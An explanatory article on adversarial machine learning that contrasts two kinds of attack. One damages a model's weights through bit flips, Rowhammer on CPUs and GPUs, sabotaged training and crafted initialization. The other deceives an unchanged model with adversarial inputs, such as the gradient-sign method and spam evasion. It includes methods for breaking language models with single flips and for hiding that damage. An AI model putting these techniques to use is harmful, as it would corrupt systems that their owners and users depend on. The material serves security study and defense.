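# Damaging a machine-learning model and deceiving it: how the two kinds of attack differ

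## Weights, inputs and threat models

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such models filter email, flag suspicious network traffic, recognise faces and read road signs for cars, and somebody may benefit from a mistake in any of these tasks.

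An attacker can cause a model to make a mistake in two ways. One is to damage the model by changing its stored numbers or disturbing the computer it runs on. The other is to leave the model unchanged and build an input that it gets wrong, which researchers commonly call "fooling" or "deceiving" the model. Both descriptions depend on what a model is made of and which parts of it the attacker can reach.

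### A model as a function

In *SoK*, a 2016 survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues treat most models as functions of an input x and weights w, which can be written f(x; w).

The x is the input, written as a list of numbers called features. For a photograph, these might be the brightness values of the pixels. The w stands for the weights, or parameters, which are the stored numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In a review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs on a machine and write that a typical system of the time might have hundreds of millions of them. The largest models since then have many more.

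Once every weight has a value, f(x; w) is a definite rule from inputs to outputs, called the model's decision function. Copies with the same weights share this function, but two models with the same code may behave quite differently if their weights differ.

If a model uses no randomness and the hardware does the arithmetic correctly, the output depends only on the input x and the weights w. The hardware condition matters because an attacker might disturb the calculation while it runs, without changing any stored weight.

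### Training and deployment

In supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, developers start with a large set of examples, each with the right answer (the label). LeCun and colleagues describe how the training procedure then runs an example through the model and measures how far the output is from the label. For each weight, it works out how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount. These numbers make up the gradient, and the procedure shifts the weights a little in the opposite direction, which lowers the error. Practitioners usually do this with a few examples at a time and repeat it until the average error stops falling.

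In deployment, the finished model processes new inputs without labels. Its weights normally stay fixed from then on, though some systems keep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), an early taxonomy of attacks, deals mainly with spam filters and intrusion detectors. Their operators retrain them periodically on fresh data, so an email that a filter classifies on Monday may be a training example by Friday.

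"Fixed" only means that the owner has stopped changing the weights. Papernot and colleagues assume that an attacker at this stage may be able to read the model's internals but cannot alter them. This assumption is a reasonable simplification for the attacks they survey, but it may not hold for every attacker, because a deployed model's weights sit in ordinary computer memory, which can be overwritten.

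### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Developers evaluate a trained model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept apart from the training data. Accuracy is the proportion of these examples for which the model's output matches the label, so a model that gets 950 out of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 95%. Accuracy estimates how well the model will do on ordinary inputs, meaning inputs from normal use that no attacker has altered.

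The estimate holds only if the test set resembles the inputs that arrive after deployment. Papernot and colleagues also point out that accuracy is an average over the inputs that tend to occur, so errors on very rare inputs hardly affect it. In the extreme case, a model could score 100% and still be wrong on a great many inputs that would never turn up by themselves. An attacker who chooses the input need not pick a common one. A fall in test accuracy is therefore good evidence that something has happened to a model, but high, steady accuracy is weak evidence of how it will handle inputs that someone has designed.

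### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real models are too large to follow number by number, but a linear classifier has the same parts and is much smaller. LeCun and colleagues describe it as a weighted sum compared with a threshold.

The input has 100 features, and each is either +1 or −1. They might record whether each of 100 properties is present or absent. The model has 100 weights, one per feature, and each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. To classify an input, the model multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results:

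score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The label is +1 if the score is positive or zero, and −1 if it is negative.

Each feature adds 0.1 to the score if its sign matches the sign of its weight and subtracts 0.1 if it doesn't. Suppose an input matches the weights in 52 places and differs in 48. Its score is 0.1 × (52 − 48) = 0.4, so the model labels it +1.

Scores could range from −10 to +10, but nearly all fall in a much narrower band. If the features behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, most of the hundred terms cancel, and the standard deviation of the score is 0.1 × √100 = 1, so typical scores are about 1 in size. An input with a score of 0.4 is closer to the boundary than most but not unusual, since about 38% of random inputs would score from −0.4 to +0.4.

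Ordinary inputs to this model contain only +1s and −1s, although the formula would accept any numbers. The classifier resembles a unit in a neural network, which computes the same kind of weighted sum and then passes it through a non-linear function. A large network consists of many such units arranged in layers.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

A system is secure or insecure only against a particular kind of attacker, which a threat model specifies. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, define a threat model as a description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They caution that this attacker is hypothetical and may not resemble anyone actually trying to break in.

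The attacker's goal might be a single wrong answer, a model too unreliable to use, or a copy of somebody else's model. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Attacks in between are called gray-box.

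Access, or capability, is about what the attacker can change or use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list several forms of it, among them:

- control of some of the training data;
- control of the model's weights ("model control");
- control of the inputs that reach the deployed model ("testing data control");
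- control of the source code;
- the ability to send queries and receive the answers ("query access").

Model control and testing data control correspond closely to the weights w and the input x in f(x; w). An attacker with model control can rewrite w, while one who controls only the testing data can choose or alter x but cannot change w.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish an attacker's knowledge, or what the attacker can observe, from access, or what the attacker can alter. The two are easy to confuse, but an attacker can have one without the other. Someone who has downloaded a copy of a model may know all its weights but be unable to change any in the copy that runs inside a car. Someone else might be able to corrupt the car's memory without knowing what the numbers there represent.

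Grosse and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access real attackers have. The conditions required by six much-studied attacks all occurred in practice. But research papers often assumed too much access, for instance in the share of the training data an attacker could alter or the number of queries they could make. Companies tended either to let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or to give them no access. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through social media and professional networks, so the proportions are only a rough guide. The six attacks did not include corrupting the memory of a deployed model, and the survey does not estimate how many attackers could do that.

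### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has traditionally sorted attackers' goals by whether they violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, a US government standard, makes these three properties the security objectives for federal systems and takes their definitions from statute. In the statute's current wording, in the *Public Printing and Documents* title of the U.S. Code, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and its disclosure. Integrity means guarding against the improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means ensuring timely and reliable access to information and its use.

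Confidentiality means much the same in machine learning as it does elsewhere. An attacker may want to extract the weights, which can be valuable property, or recover private records from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the field tends to use "privacy" for both. These attacks need not cause the model to make mistakes, so they matter less to the contrast between damage and deception. However, an attacker who steals the weights can then use them to mount white-box attacks.

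Availability has a slightly broader meaning for a model than for an office network, where it usually fails when a server goes down and nobody gets an answer. A model can answer promptly and still be useless, so Huang and colleagues count an attack as a breach of availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes effectively unusable. Grosse and colleagues use the word for a fall in overall performance. Papernot and colleagues, however, regard availability as ill defined for a model in isolation and apply it to the whole system around the model.

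The meaning of integrity changes more. In the statute it is a property of stored information, which in a model most naturally means the weights. Altering them without permission violates their integrity, whatever the effect on the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues instead define an integrity violation by the outputs. The attacker forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce predictions that suit the attacker. A crafted input can do this without changing any weights, so it violates integrity by their definition but leaves the weights' integrity intact by the statute's.

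The distinction between damage and deception does not match the NIST taxonomy's distinction between attacks on availability and attacks on integrity. Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the weights during training, under both headings. The three properties describe what an attacker achieves, whether through the weights or through the input.

### Two failures at a stop sign

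Papernot and colleagues use a car that reads road signs as one of their main examples. A camera takes a picture, software turns the picture into features, the model returns a label such as "stop sign", and the car brakes in response.

In the first failure, someone has corrupted the memory that holds the model's weights. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) explains how an attacker's software can do this without anyone opening up the car's computer. By accessing neighbouring rows of memory in the right pattern, the software can flip single bits in a memory chip, including bits that belong to a network's weights. The sign at the junction is clean and the camera works, but the model returns "speed limit" and the car drives on.

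In the second case, someone has altered the sign at the junction with stickers or paint. A driver might take the changes for wear or graffiti, but the model classifies the sign as a speed limit and the car drives on. The attacker has not touched the car, and its model still has the weights the manufacturer installed. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and Vassilev and colleagues count stop signs misread as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases.

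A passenger could not tell these failures apart, and neither could an investigator who had only the model's output label. In terms of f(x; w), the attacker changed either the input x or the weights w to produce the wrong output. An attacker can also combine the two methods. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes an attack that alters the input image and injects faults into the memory. The repairs, however, have little in common, since a mechanic has to restore the car's software in one case and somebody has to clean a sign in the other. This leaves open whether these are two kinds of attack or one.

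## Damaging a model: changes to its weights or operation

Tampering with a model is any unauthorised change to its weights or operation. Tampering damages the model if it makes the model do worse on ordinary inputs in general. If someone corrupts a car's memory and this makes it misread a clean stop sign, they have both tampered with the model and damaged it. A lot of tampering does no damage, because a large network usually works much as before when one weight changes a little. Attackers can also tamper with a model so that it gives an output they chose, which is harder to classify.

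### Degrees of damage

Researchers usually measure damage by the fall in accuracy on a test set. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, express it as the share of the original accuracy that the model has lost:

accuracy reduction = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has an accuracy reduction of 25%.

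The most severe level of damage is collapse, where the outputs no longer depend on the input in any useful way. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, put this point at "chance accuracy", the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. That is 0.1% for an image classifier with 1,000 equally common classes and about 25% for a test with four options per question. A broken language model can score below chance on such a test because it may print something that matches none of the options.

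Detuning is at the mild end of the scale of damage. The model still runs and its outputs look normal, but it makes more mistakes. There is no agreed threshold for how much worse a model must perform to count as detuned, and a small fall in accuracy can mean a large rise in errors. For example, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% makes twice as many mistakes.

An attacker can also damage a model without changing its weights. One method, listed by Galil and colleagues, is to disturb a chip's voltage or clock, which can make the chip calculate wrongly. Abumandour and colleagues describe earlier attacks that flip bits in program code, such as the library of mathematical routines that a model shares with other software on the same machine. Reloading the weights would not repair this damage. Most of the published evidence, however, concerns attacks on the weights.

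### What one bit can do to a number

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and the effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits and on the number format. Galil and colleagues give the layout of the common 32-bit floating-point format, which has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits e and 23 fraction bits m:

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

A floating-point weight is stored in base-two scientific notation, with a sign, a fraction and an exponent. Flipping a bit in the fraction changes the weight by at most half its value, and flipping the sign bit reverses its sign. Flipping an exponent bit can change the weight far more. Trained weights are mostly smaller than 1 in magnitude, so the top exponent bit is normally 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

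The effect is smaller in a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, but still enormous. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5 that becomes 32,768 when its top exponent bit flips.

Many deployed models instead store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, which is called quantization. Each integer, from −128 to 127, counts steps of a fixed size, chosen so that 127 corresponds to the largest weight in the layer by magnitude. Flipping a bit can move a weight across the layer's original range of weights, but not far outside it.

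### One damaged weight in the 100-feature classifier

The classifier from the previous section has 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and its label is the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose a fault changes the first weight from 0.1 to 1000. (Flipping the top exponent bit in the 16-bit format would give about 6,550, so 1000 is a round stand-in.) The first term of the sum is now +1000 or −1000. The other 99 terms together can add or subtract at most 9.9, so the first feature alone determines the label.

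The input that matched the weights in 52 places scored 0.4 before the change. If its first feature is −1, that feature used to subtract 0.1 from the score and now subtracts 1000, so the score falls to −999.5. The label changes from +1 to −1 although the other 99 features and their weights are unchanged.

The damaged model still agrees with the old labels slightly more than half the time, because the first feature used to have one vote in a hundred. Suppose the first feature votes for +1, and treat the other features as independent tosses of a fair coin:

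- In 50% of cases, the other 99 votes also favour +1, so the old and new labels agree.
- In about 8% of cases, they favour −1 by exactly one vote, so the old score was zero, a tie.
- In the remaining 42%, they favour −1 by more than that, and the labels disagree.

The same proportions hold if the first feature votes for −1. Excluding ties, agreement is 50 / (50 + 42), or about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

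Any value above 9.9 has the same effect, so a weight of a million would do no more harm than a weight of 10. Smaller changes do less harm. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.1 in the 16-bit format. This time a score of zero counts as +1, which is the classifier's rule.

| Bit that flips | New weight | Labels that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Second exponent bit | 0.0004 | 96% |
| Sign bit | −0.1 | 92% |
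| Third exponent bit | 1.6 | 59% |
| Top exponent bit | about 6,550 | 54% |

The first two rows show detuning, provided the old labels were mostly right, and the last two are close to collapse. If the same classifier stored its weights as 8-bit integers, no single flip could change more than about 4% of the labels. The weight 0.1 would be stored as the integer 127, and flipping its top bit would give −1, a weight of almost zero.

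### Random flips and searched flips

The difference between the formats explains an experiment that set the pattern for later work. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The weights of the 8-bit version take up about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 of them at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 well-chosen bits lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing.

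The full-precision version of the same model, with 32-bit floating-point weights, was much more fragile. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight was enough to make it malfunction. An attacker who could not control which bit flipped would hit a top exponent bit only once in 32 tries on average.

To find the 13 bits, Rakin and colleagues used the gradient, which training uses to lower the error. The attacker runs a few hundred sample inputs through the model and uses the gradient to look for the bits whose flips should raise the error most. The gradient is only a rough guide, because it estimates the effect of tiny changes to a weight and a flip makes a larger change. The search therefore tries the most promising flip in each layer, measures the resulting error and keeps the most harmful flip. It then repeats the process on the damaged model.

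This is a white-box attack, since the attacker has to know all the weights. The attacker does not need the training data or even correct labels, because they can treat the undamaged model's outputs as the right answers.

The effect of a flip also depends on where it is in the network. When Rakin and colleagues made 20 flips in the first layer of another image classifier, VGG16, its accuracy on a ten-class test fell to 10%. The same number of flips in the last layer left it at about 85%. They attribute this to errors near the start growing as they pass through the later layers, but warn that this explanation may be too simple for other architectures.

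Attacks on the weights could not push accuracy on a ten-class image test below about 10%. The same damaged weights process every image, and a model whose outputs have become random is still right one time in ten. An attacker who alters the images can work on each one separately and make the model misclassify all of them.

### Attacks that need less knowledge

A gradient search requires computing power, sample inputs and a copy of the model. Later work has removed these requirements one at a time.

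Galil and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to the stored weights but has no data and never runs the model. The attacker flips the sign bits of the largest weights in the first few layers. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. At the end of training, small changes to a weight hardly affect the error, so what matters most is the curvature H, which measures how steeply the error bends upwards as the weight moves away from its trained value. The flip then raises the error by roughly 2θ²H. If H is similar across a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most harm.

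Galil and colleagues tested this on 48 ImageNet classifiers. Ten flips removed more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 of them. Many of the models showed no consistent loss even after 100,000 random sign flips. The simple rule was not much worse than a gradient search. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, it needed eight flips to remove 99.7% of the accuracy, compared with five for the search that Rakin and colleagues introduced.

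Abumandour and colleagues go further with an attack that doesn't require the values of the weights. The attacker needs to know only the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers and the sizes and formats of the stored arrays of numbers. The attack exploits the fact that 8-bit quantized models still contain a few small arrays in a more precise format. Developers keep these arrays, such as the constants that each layer adds to its sums, in that format because rounding them would harm accuracy.

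A flip in one of these small arrays does far more harm than a flip in an ordinary weight. In ResNet-18, the median loss from a single random flip was 75 percentage points in a high-precision array and zero in the 8-bit weights. The small arrays make up less than a tenth of the stored bits in every model tested, and usually much less, so a flip at a random position nearly always misses them. Attackers who flip bits only in these arrays hardly need to choose which ones.

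An attacker who knows where a model's sensitive arrays are can break it by flipping bits inside them at random. The researchers tried this on ten models, including four language models. Assuming every intended flip succeeded, at least 81.5% of the runs on each model ended at chance accuracy, and the median successful run needed at most 24 flips. The contrast between 13 chosen flips and 100 harmless random ones therefore holds only if the random flips are spread over the whole model.

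### Single flips in language models

The evidence is mixed on whether having billions of weights lets a large language model tolerate a few wrong ones. The outcome depends heavily on how the attacker chooses which bit to change.

Guo and colleagues looked for single bit flips that would break a language model while keeping the changed weight within the normal range of its layer. Staying within that range makes the change harder to spot and avoids the numerical errors that an enormous weight can cause. They ranked candidates by multiplying each weight's gradient by the largest change a flip could make within the range, then tested the top 100. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with 14 billion parameters.

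They attacked seven models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. In a 16-bit format, one flip reduced every model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from between 53% and 77% to 0%. When they restricted the attack to 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. Each result is the best of three runs on only 100 test examples, which favours the attacker, but luck could hardly explain a fall from 77% to zero. Flips chosen on MMLU also damaged performance on other tasks. Accuracy on a school-level science test fell from 79% to 32% in one model and from 83% to 41% in another, and both models fell to zero on a set of mathematical word problems.

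Galil and colleagues applied their sign-flip rule to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model made of many smaller "expert" networks, only a few of which process each piece of text. Two flips in two different experts reduced its score on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0% and made it repeat the same sentence. After 27 random sign flips, it still scored 70%. Random flips of the top exponent bit did much more harm, and a single one lowered the score to 6%. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, however, 30 sign flips in the early layers reduced accuracy by only 2.3%, and the attack succeeded only when it could use all the layers.

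Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, measured the harm from flipping single bits in three language models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They used five published methods to select 64 bits in each model, looking for the most harmful flips. They flipped each selected bit separately in an 8-bit version of the weights and restored the model before trying the next one.

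Flipping many of the selected bits had almost no effect. The data-free rule of Galil and colleagues picked 192 bits across the three models, and 191 of them removed less than 10% of the accuracy when flipped. That rule was meant for several flips at once, so this was a hard test for it. With the 2019 search, 44 of 64 bits removed at least half the accuracy on Mistral, but only three of 64 did on Gemma. AttentionBreaker was the most damaging method on Mistral, where 62 of its 64 bits caused a loss that large, but none did on Gemma.

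AttentionBreaker reduced Llama's accuracy by between 10% and 50% with 63 of the 64 bits. Llama scored only 47% to begin with, on questions with four options, so even a fall to guessing (25%) would have been a relative loss of 47% and still counted in this middle group. Much of the damage was probably severe, because Llama's predictions of ordinary text became drastically worse with 61 of the bits.

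Without searching again, Wang and colleagues then flipped the bits at the same positions in nine models that take both images and text and contain a version of one of the three language models. Flipping all 64 AttentionBreaker bits from Llama cut the Llama-based models' accuracy on questions about images by at least half. An attacker may therefore be able to study a model that anyone can download and then damage a different product built on it.

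Someone who checks only a model's test score might not notice that the model has been damaged. The 2019 search found at least 14 bits in Llama that, when changed individually, reduced its accuracy by less than 10% but made it give the same answer to more than half the questions. For most of these bits, that answer was "A".

### Detuning and hidden damage

Gibberish and endless repetition tend to reveal an attack. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for bit flips that would make a language model's answers wrong but keep its text readable. Their search lowered the probability of important words in the model's original answers, such as "Everest" in an answer about the tallest mountain, and penalised any rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

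In an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, flipping 50 bits reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the naturalness of the answers from 0 to 100, and this score fell only from 66.0 to 63.0. The damaged model named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the tallest mountain in the world, in an ordinary sentence. Without the penalty on perplexity, accuracy fell to zero and the naturalness score to 8.5.

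However, the naturalness score is generous. GPT-4o was instructed to be tolerant and to ignore whether an answer was correct or logical, and it could still give awkward or even meaningless text a score between 60 and 80. Asked about the theory of relativity, the damaged model produced a vague sentence about paragraphs being "a bit more complicated". A reader would probably notice that something was wrong, though perhaps not that someone had attacked the model.

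SilentStriker is therefore a poor example of mild damage. A model that fails nine problems in ten has almost collapsed at that task, even if its answers are fluent. The damage resembles detuning because the outputs look normal, and a user may take a wrong answer for an ordinary language-model mistake.

An attacker can also damage a model before it has learned anything. Training starts from a set of random weights, and the result depends partly on their arrangement. In *Adversarial Initialization* (2019), Grosse, Trost and colleagues showed that an attacker can make training fail or slow down just by reordering these weights. In their experiments, this limited accuracy to about 50% on MNIST, an easy collection of handwritten digits, or doubled the training time. The attacker did not need to know the data or the task. Reordering the weights does not change their average or spread, so checking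 those would not reveal the attack. The developer might blame the data or the design of the network, but could undo the attack by drawing new random weights.

### How real the hardware route is

Most of these results come from simulated faults. Rakin, Guo, Wang, Xu and their colleagues flipped bits in software and measured the effect on the model, while Galil and colleagues assumed the attacker can already write to the weights. Such experiments measure how much harm a bit flip would do, but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

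Rowhammer, the technique behind the corrupted memory in the stop-sign example, is the best-known way to flip a bit without permission to write to the memory. A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program reads certain rows repeatedly, charge leaks faster from the rows next to them, and some bits flip. Only a few cells are weak enough for this, and their positions are fixed when the chip is made. Attackers have to find the weak cells and get the computer to store the part of the model they want to change there.

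This is a serious obstacle to an attack that needs to flip one exact bit. Abumandour and colleagues calculated the odds for an unusually resistant chip, in which one bit in 100 million can flip. One gigabyte of memory contains 262,144 blocks that could hold the relevant part of the model. Each block has a one in 100 million chance of a weak cell at the exact position, so an attacker who has examined the whole gigabyte has about a 0.26% chance of finding a suitable block. For an attack that needs 28 exact bits, the chance is practically zero. If the attack can use any bit in the small high-precision arrays, the chance of at least one useful flip is about 95% or more for the six image and speech models in the calculation.

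The attack also worked on a real desktop computer with current software and the usual Rowhammer protection in its memory chips. In the median run, all four language models fell to 25% accuracy on MMLU, which is chance, and ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6% on a ten-class image test. The attacker's program had no special privileges, but it had to run on the same machine as the model. The experiment used the computer's main memory, and the attack would not work on a processor that keeps the sensitive arrays in memory on the chip itself.

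Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar showed that Rowhammer works there too. They flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 card, and a single flip in an exponent cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The hardware uses them to find and correct a single wrong bit in a group. This takes up some memory and slows the card down.

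Two attacks from 2026 have made defense harder. *GPUBreach* used Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that control which parts of a GPU's memory each program can use. Corrupting these tables can give an attacker access to the memory in general, so the attack no longer depends on the right weight being stored in a weak cell. *GPUThor* defeated error-correcting memory on some cards. Error correction still stops simpler attacks, but owners of those cards can no longer rely on it alone.

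Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* They report that they flipped a chosen bit in a language model's file in as little as 31.7 seconds, over an ordinary network connection, and that the model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to zero. Calling the attack "remote" is a little misleading, because the attacker still has to run a program on the victim's machine. The preprint also makes broad claims about the effects of single flips, which fit poorly with the large differences Wang and colleagues found between models and methods. Its findings would need independent confirmation.

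In all of these laboratory demonstrations, the researchers attacked their own machines and models. None of them reports that a criminal or a hostile state has used bit flips to damage a model in service. Someone who can run programs on a company's servers may also have easier ways to do harm, such as replacing the model file. Owners can detect many changes to the stored weights by running integrity checks.

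### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of deliberate sabotage outside a laboratory involved an intern with ordinary access at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 the company said that it had dismissed the intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project.

People on social media were already claiming that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance said that these claims contained exaggerations and that the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. Chinese media later reported that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars), though that figure does not establish how much the company lost.

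The dismissal and the company's accusation are well documented, but the method and the cost are not. Posts online described malicious code that altered or interrupted training runs, but ByteDance did not publish a technical account that would confirm this. If the posts are right, the intern tampered with the process that produces the weights and did not need weak memory cells or a search for vulnerable bits. The immediate harm would have been failed experiments and wasted computing time, since the model was still in development and had no users to mislead.

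## Deceiving a model: inputs crafted against what it has learned

An attacker who cannot access a model's weights may still control its inputs. Spammers write the emails that a spam filter classifies, and anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

In the notation f(x; w), the weights w stay fixed and the attacker looks for a change d to the input, chosen from some set of permitted changes. If y is the right label, there are two versions of the attack:

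- In an untargeted attack, any wrong output will do, so the attacker needs f(x + d; w) ≠ y.
- In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong output t, so f(x + d; w) = t.

Evasion means using the altered input x + d, an adversarial example, against a deployed model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses "targeted" in a second sense, for attacks on particular inputs or users rather than indiscriminate attacks on any input. It calls the choice of a particular wrong output a "specific" error.

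The right answer has to stay the same when the input changes. Someone who replaces a stop sign with a real speed-limit sign changes the model's output, but the model has made no mistake. Researchers usually deal with this by keeping d so small that a person would still give the label y. Serban and colleagues list three common ways to measure the size of d: the number of features that change, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two inputs, and the largest change to any one feature. These limits make experiments comparable, but a real attacker doesn't have to follow them. Stickers on a stop sign are easy to see, but the attack works as long as nobody removes them.

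### The gradient-sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the gradient to change the input instead of the weights, and to raise the error instead of lowering it. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the input x through the model and compute the error J(w, x, y) for the right label y.
2. Keep the weights fixed and work out, for each feature, how fast the error would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly. These numbers are the gradient with respect to x.
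3. Keep only the sign of each number.
4. Multiply the signs by ε, the largest change allowed to any feature, and add the result to the input.

As a formula, the change is

d = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(w, x, y))

Step 3 discards the sizes because the limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker does best by changing every feature by the full ε, even those that matter little. For a linear classifier, no other change within the limit does more harm. For a deep network the result is only approximate, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient after each one and pulls back any feature that has moved further than ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker calculates the error for the chosen label t instead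 of y and moves the features in the direction that lowers it.

Goodfellow and colleagues used one step of the method to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The change to each pixel was about the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, they allowed changes of a quarter of the range from black to white. These changes are visible, but people can still read the digits. A small neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

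### The crafted input in the 100-feature classifier

The classifier from the earlier sections has 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1. An input that matches their signs in 52 places scores 0.4, so the classifier labels it +1. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.06, which is 3% of the distance from −1 to +1.

To lower the score, the attacker moves every feature against the sign of its weight. A feature with a weight of +0.1 goes down by 0.06, and a feature with a weight of −0.1 goes up by 0.06. Each of the 100 terms in the sum then falls by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. The score therefore falls by 0.6, from 0.4 to −0.2, which changes the label to −1.

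Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each feature moves up or down by 0.06, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.006 × √100 = 0.06. The label would change only if at least 84 of the 100 features moved in the harmful direction, which has a roughly one in a trillion chance of happening.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with n features and weights of average size m, the crafted change shifts the score by εmn. The typical score of a random input to this classifier is m√n, so the shift is ε√n times as large. A classifier of the same kind with 10,000 features would be as easy to fool with changes of 0.006 as this one is with changes of 0.06. Images often have far more than 10,000 pixel values, which helps explain why changes to them can be too small to see.

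Some inputs are harder to attack than others. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 text, gives a formula for the change that exactly reverses a linear classifier's score. In this classifier, the absolute values of the weights sum to 10, so every feature must change by twice the score divided by 10. The required change is 0.08 for a score of 0.4 and 0.6 for a score of 3. By changing each feature by 0.06, the attacker could alter the label of about 45% of random inputs.

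The attack affects only the altered input, whereas the single damaged weight of 1000 in the previous section changed nearly half of all labels. The attacker can sometimes reuse a change, since in a linear classifier the same change d lowers the score of every input. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar "universal" changes for neural networks, where one small pattern causes errors on most images, though the attacker still has to add the pattern to each image.

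Ordinary inputs to this classifier contain only +1s and −1s, so a simple check would catch a value of 0.94. An attacker restricted to valid values could instead flip three features whose signs match those of their weights. Each flip lowers the score by 0.2, so the three together again take it from 0.4 to −0.2, and the altered input would pass the check.

### Evasion outside the laboratory

Flipping a few features is close to what spammers do. Biggio and Roli trace research on such attacks back to 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few words in a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words typical of legitimate email. From 2005 they also put the message inside an image, and when filters began to extract text from images, they added noise to the images.

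Spammers and malware authors face different limits from the attacks studied in image research. A spam email must still be persuasive, and malware must still run once disguised. A change to a program's numerical features may therefore fool the model but not correspond to any working program.

The attacker also rarely knows the weights. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks on models that return only an answer or a confidence score typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Other attacks need no calculation. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures of somebody else. The count does not separate successful attempts from failed ones.

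### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to linearity. Networks that are easy to train consist largely of weighted sums, so many tiny changes can add up, as they do in the 100-feature classifier. They also tested a network whose units respond only near particular points. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Such networks generalise poorly, so they were not a practical replacement.

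The linear explanation is incomplete for deep networks. Many of them are piecewise linear, which means they behave exactly like a linear classifier within a small region and change behaviour at its border. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small changes may still add up in such a network, but the 100-feature classifier is only a rough model of how.

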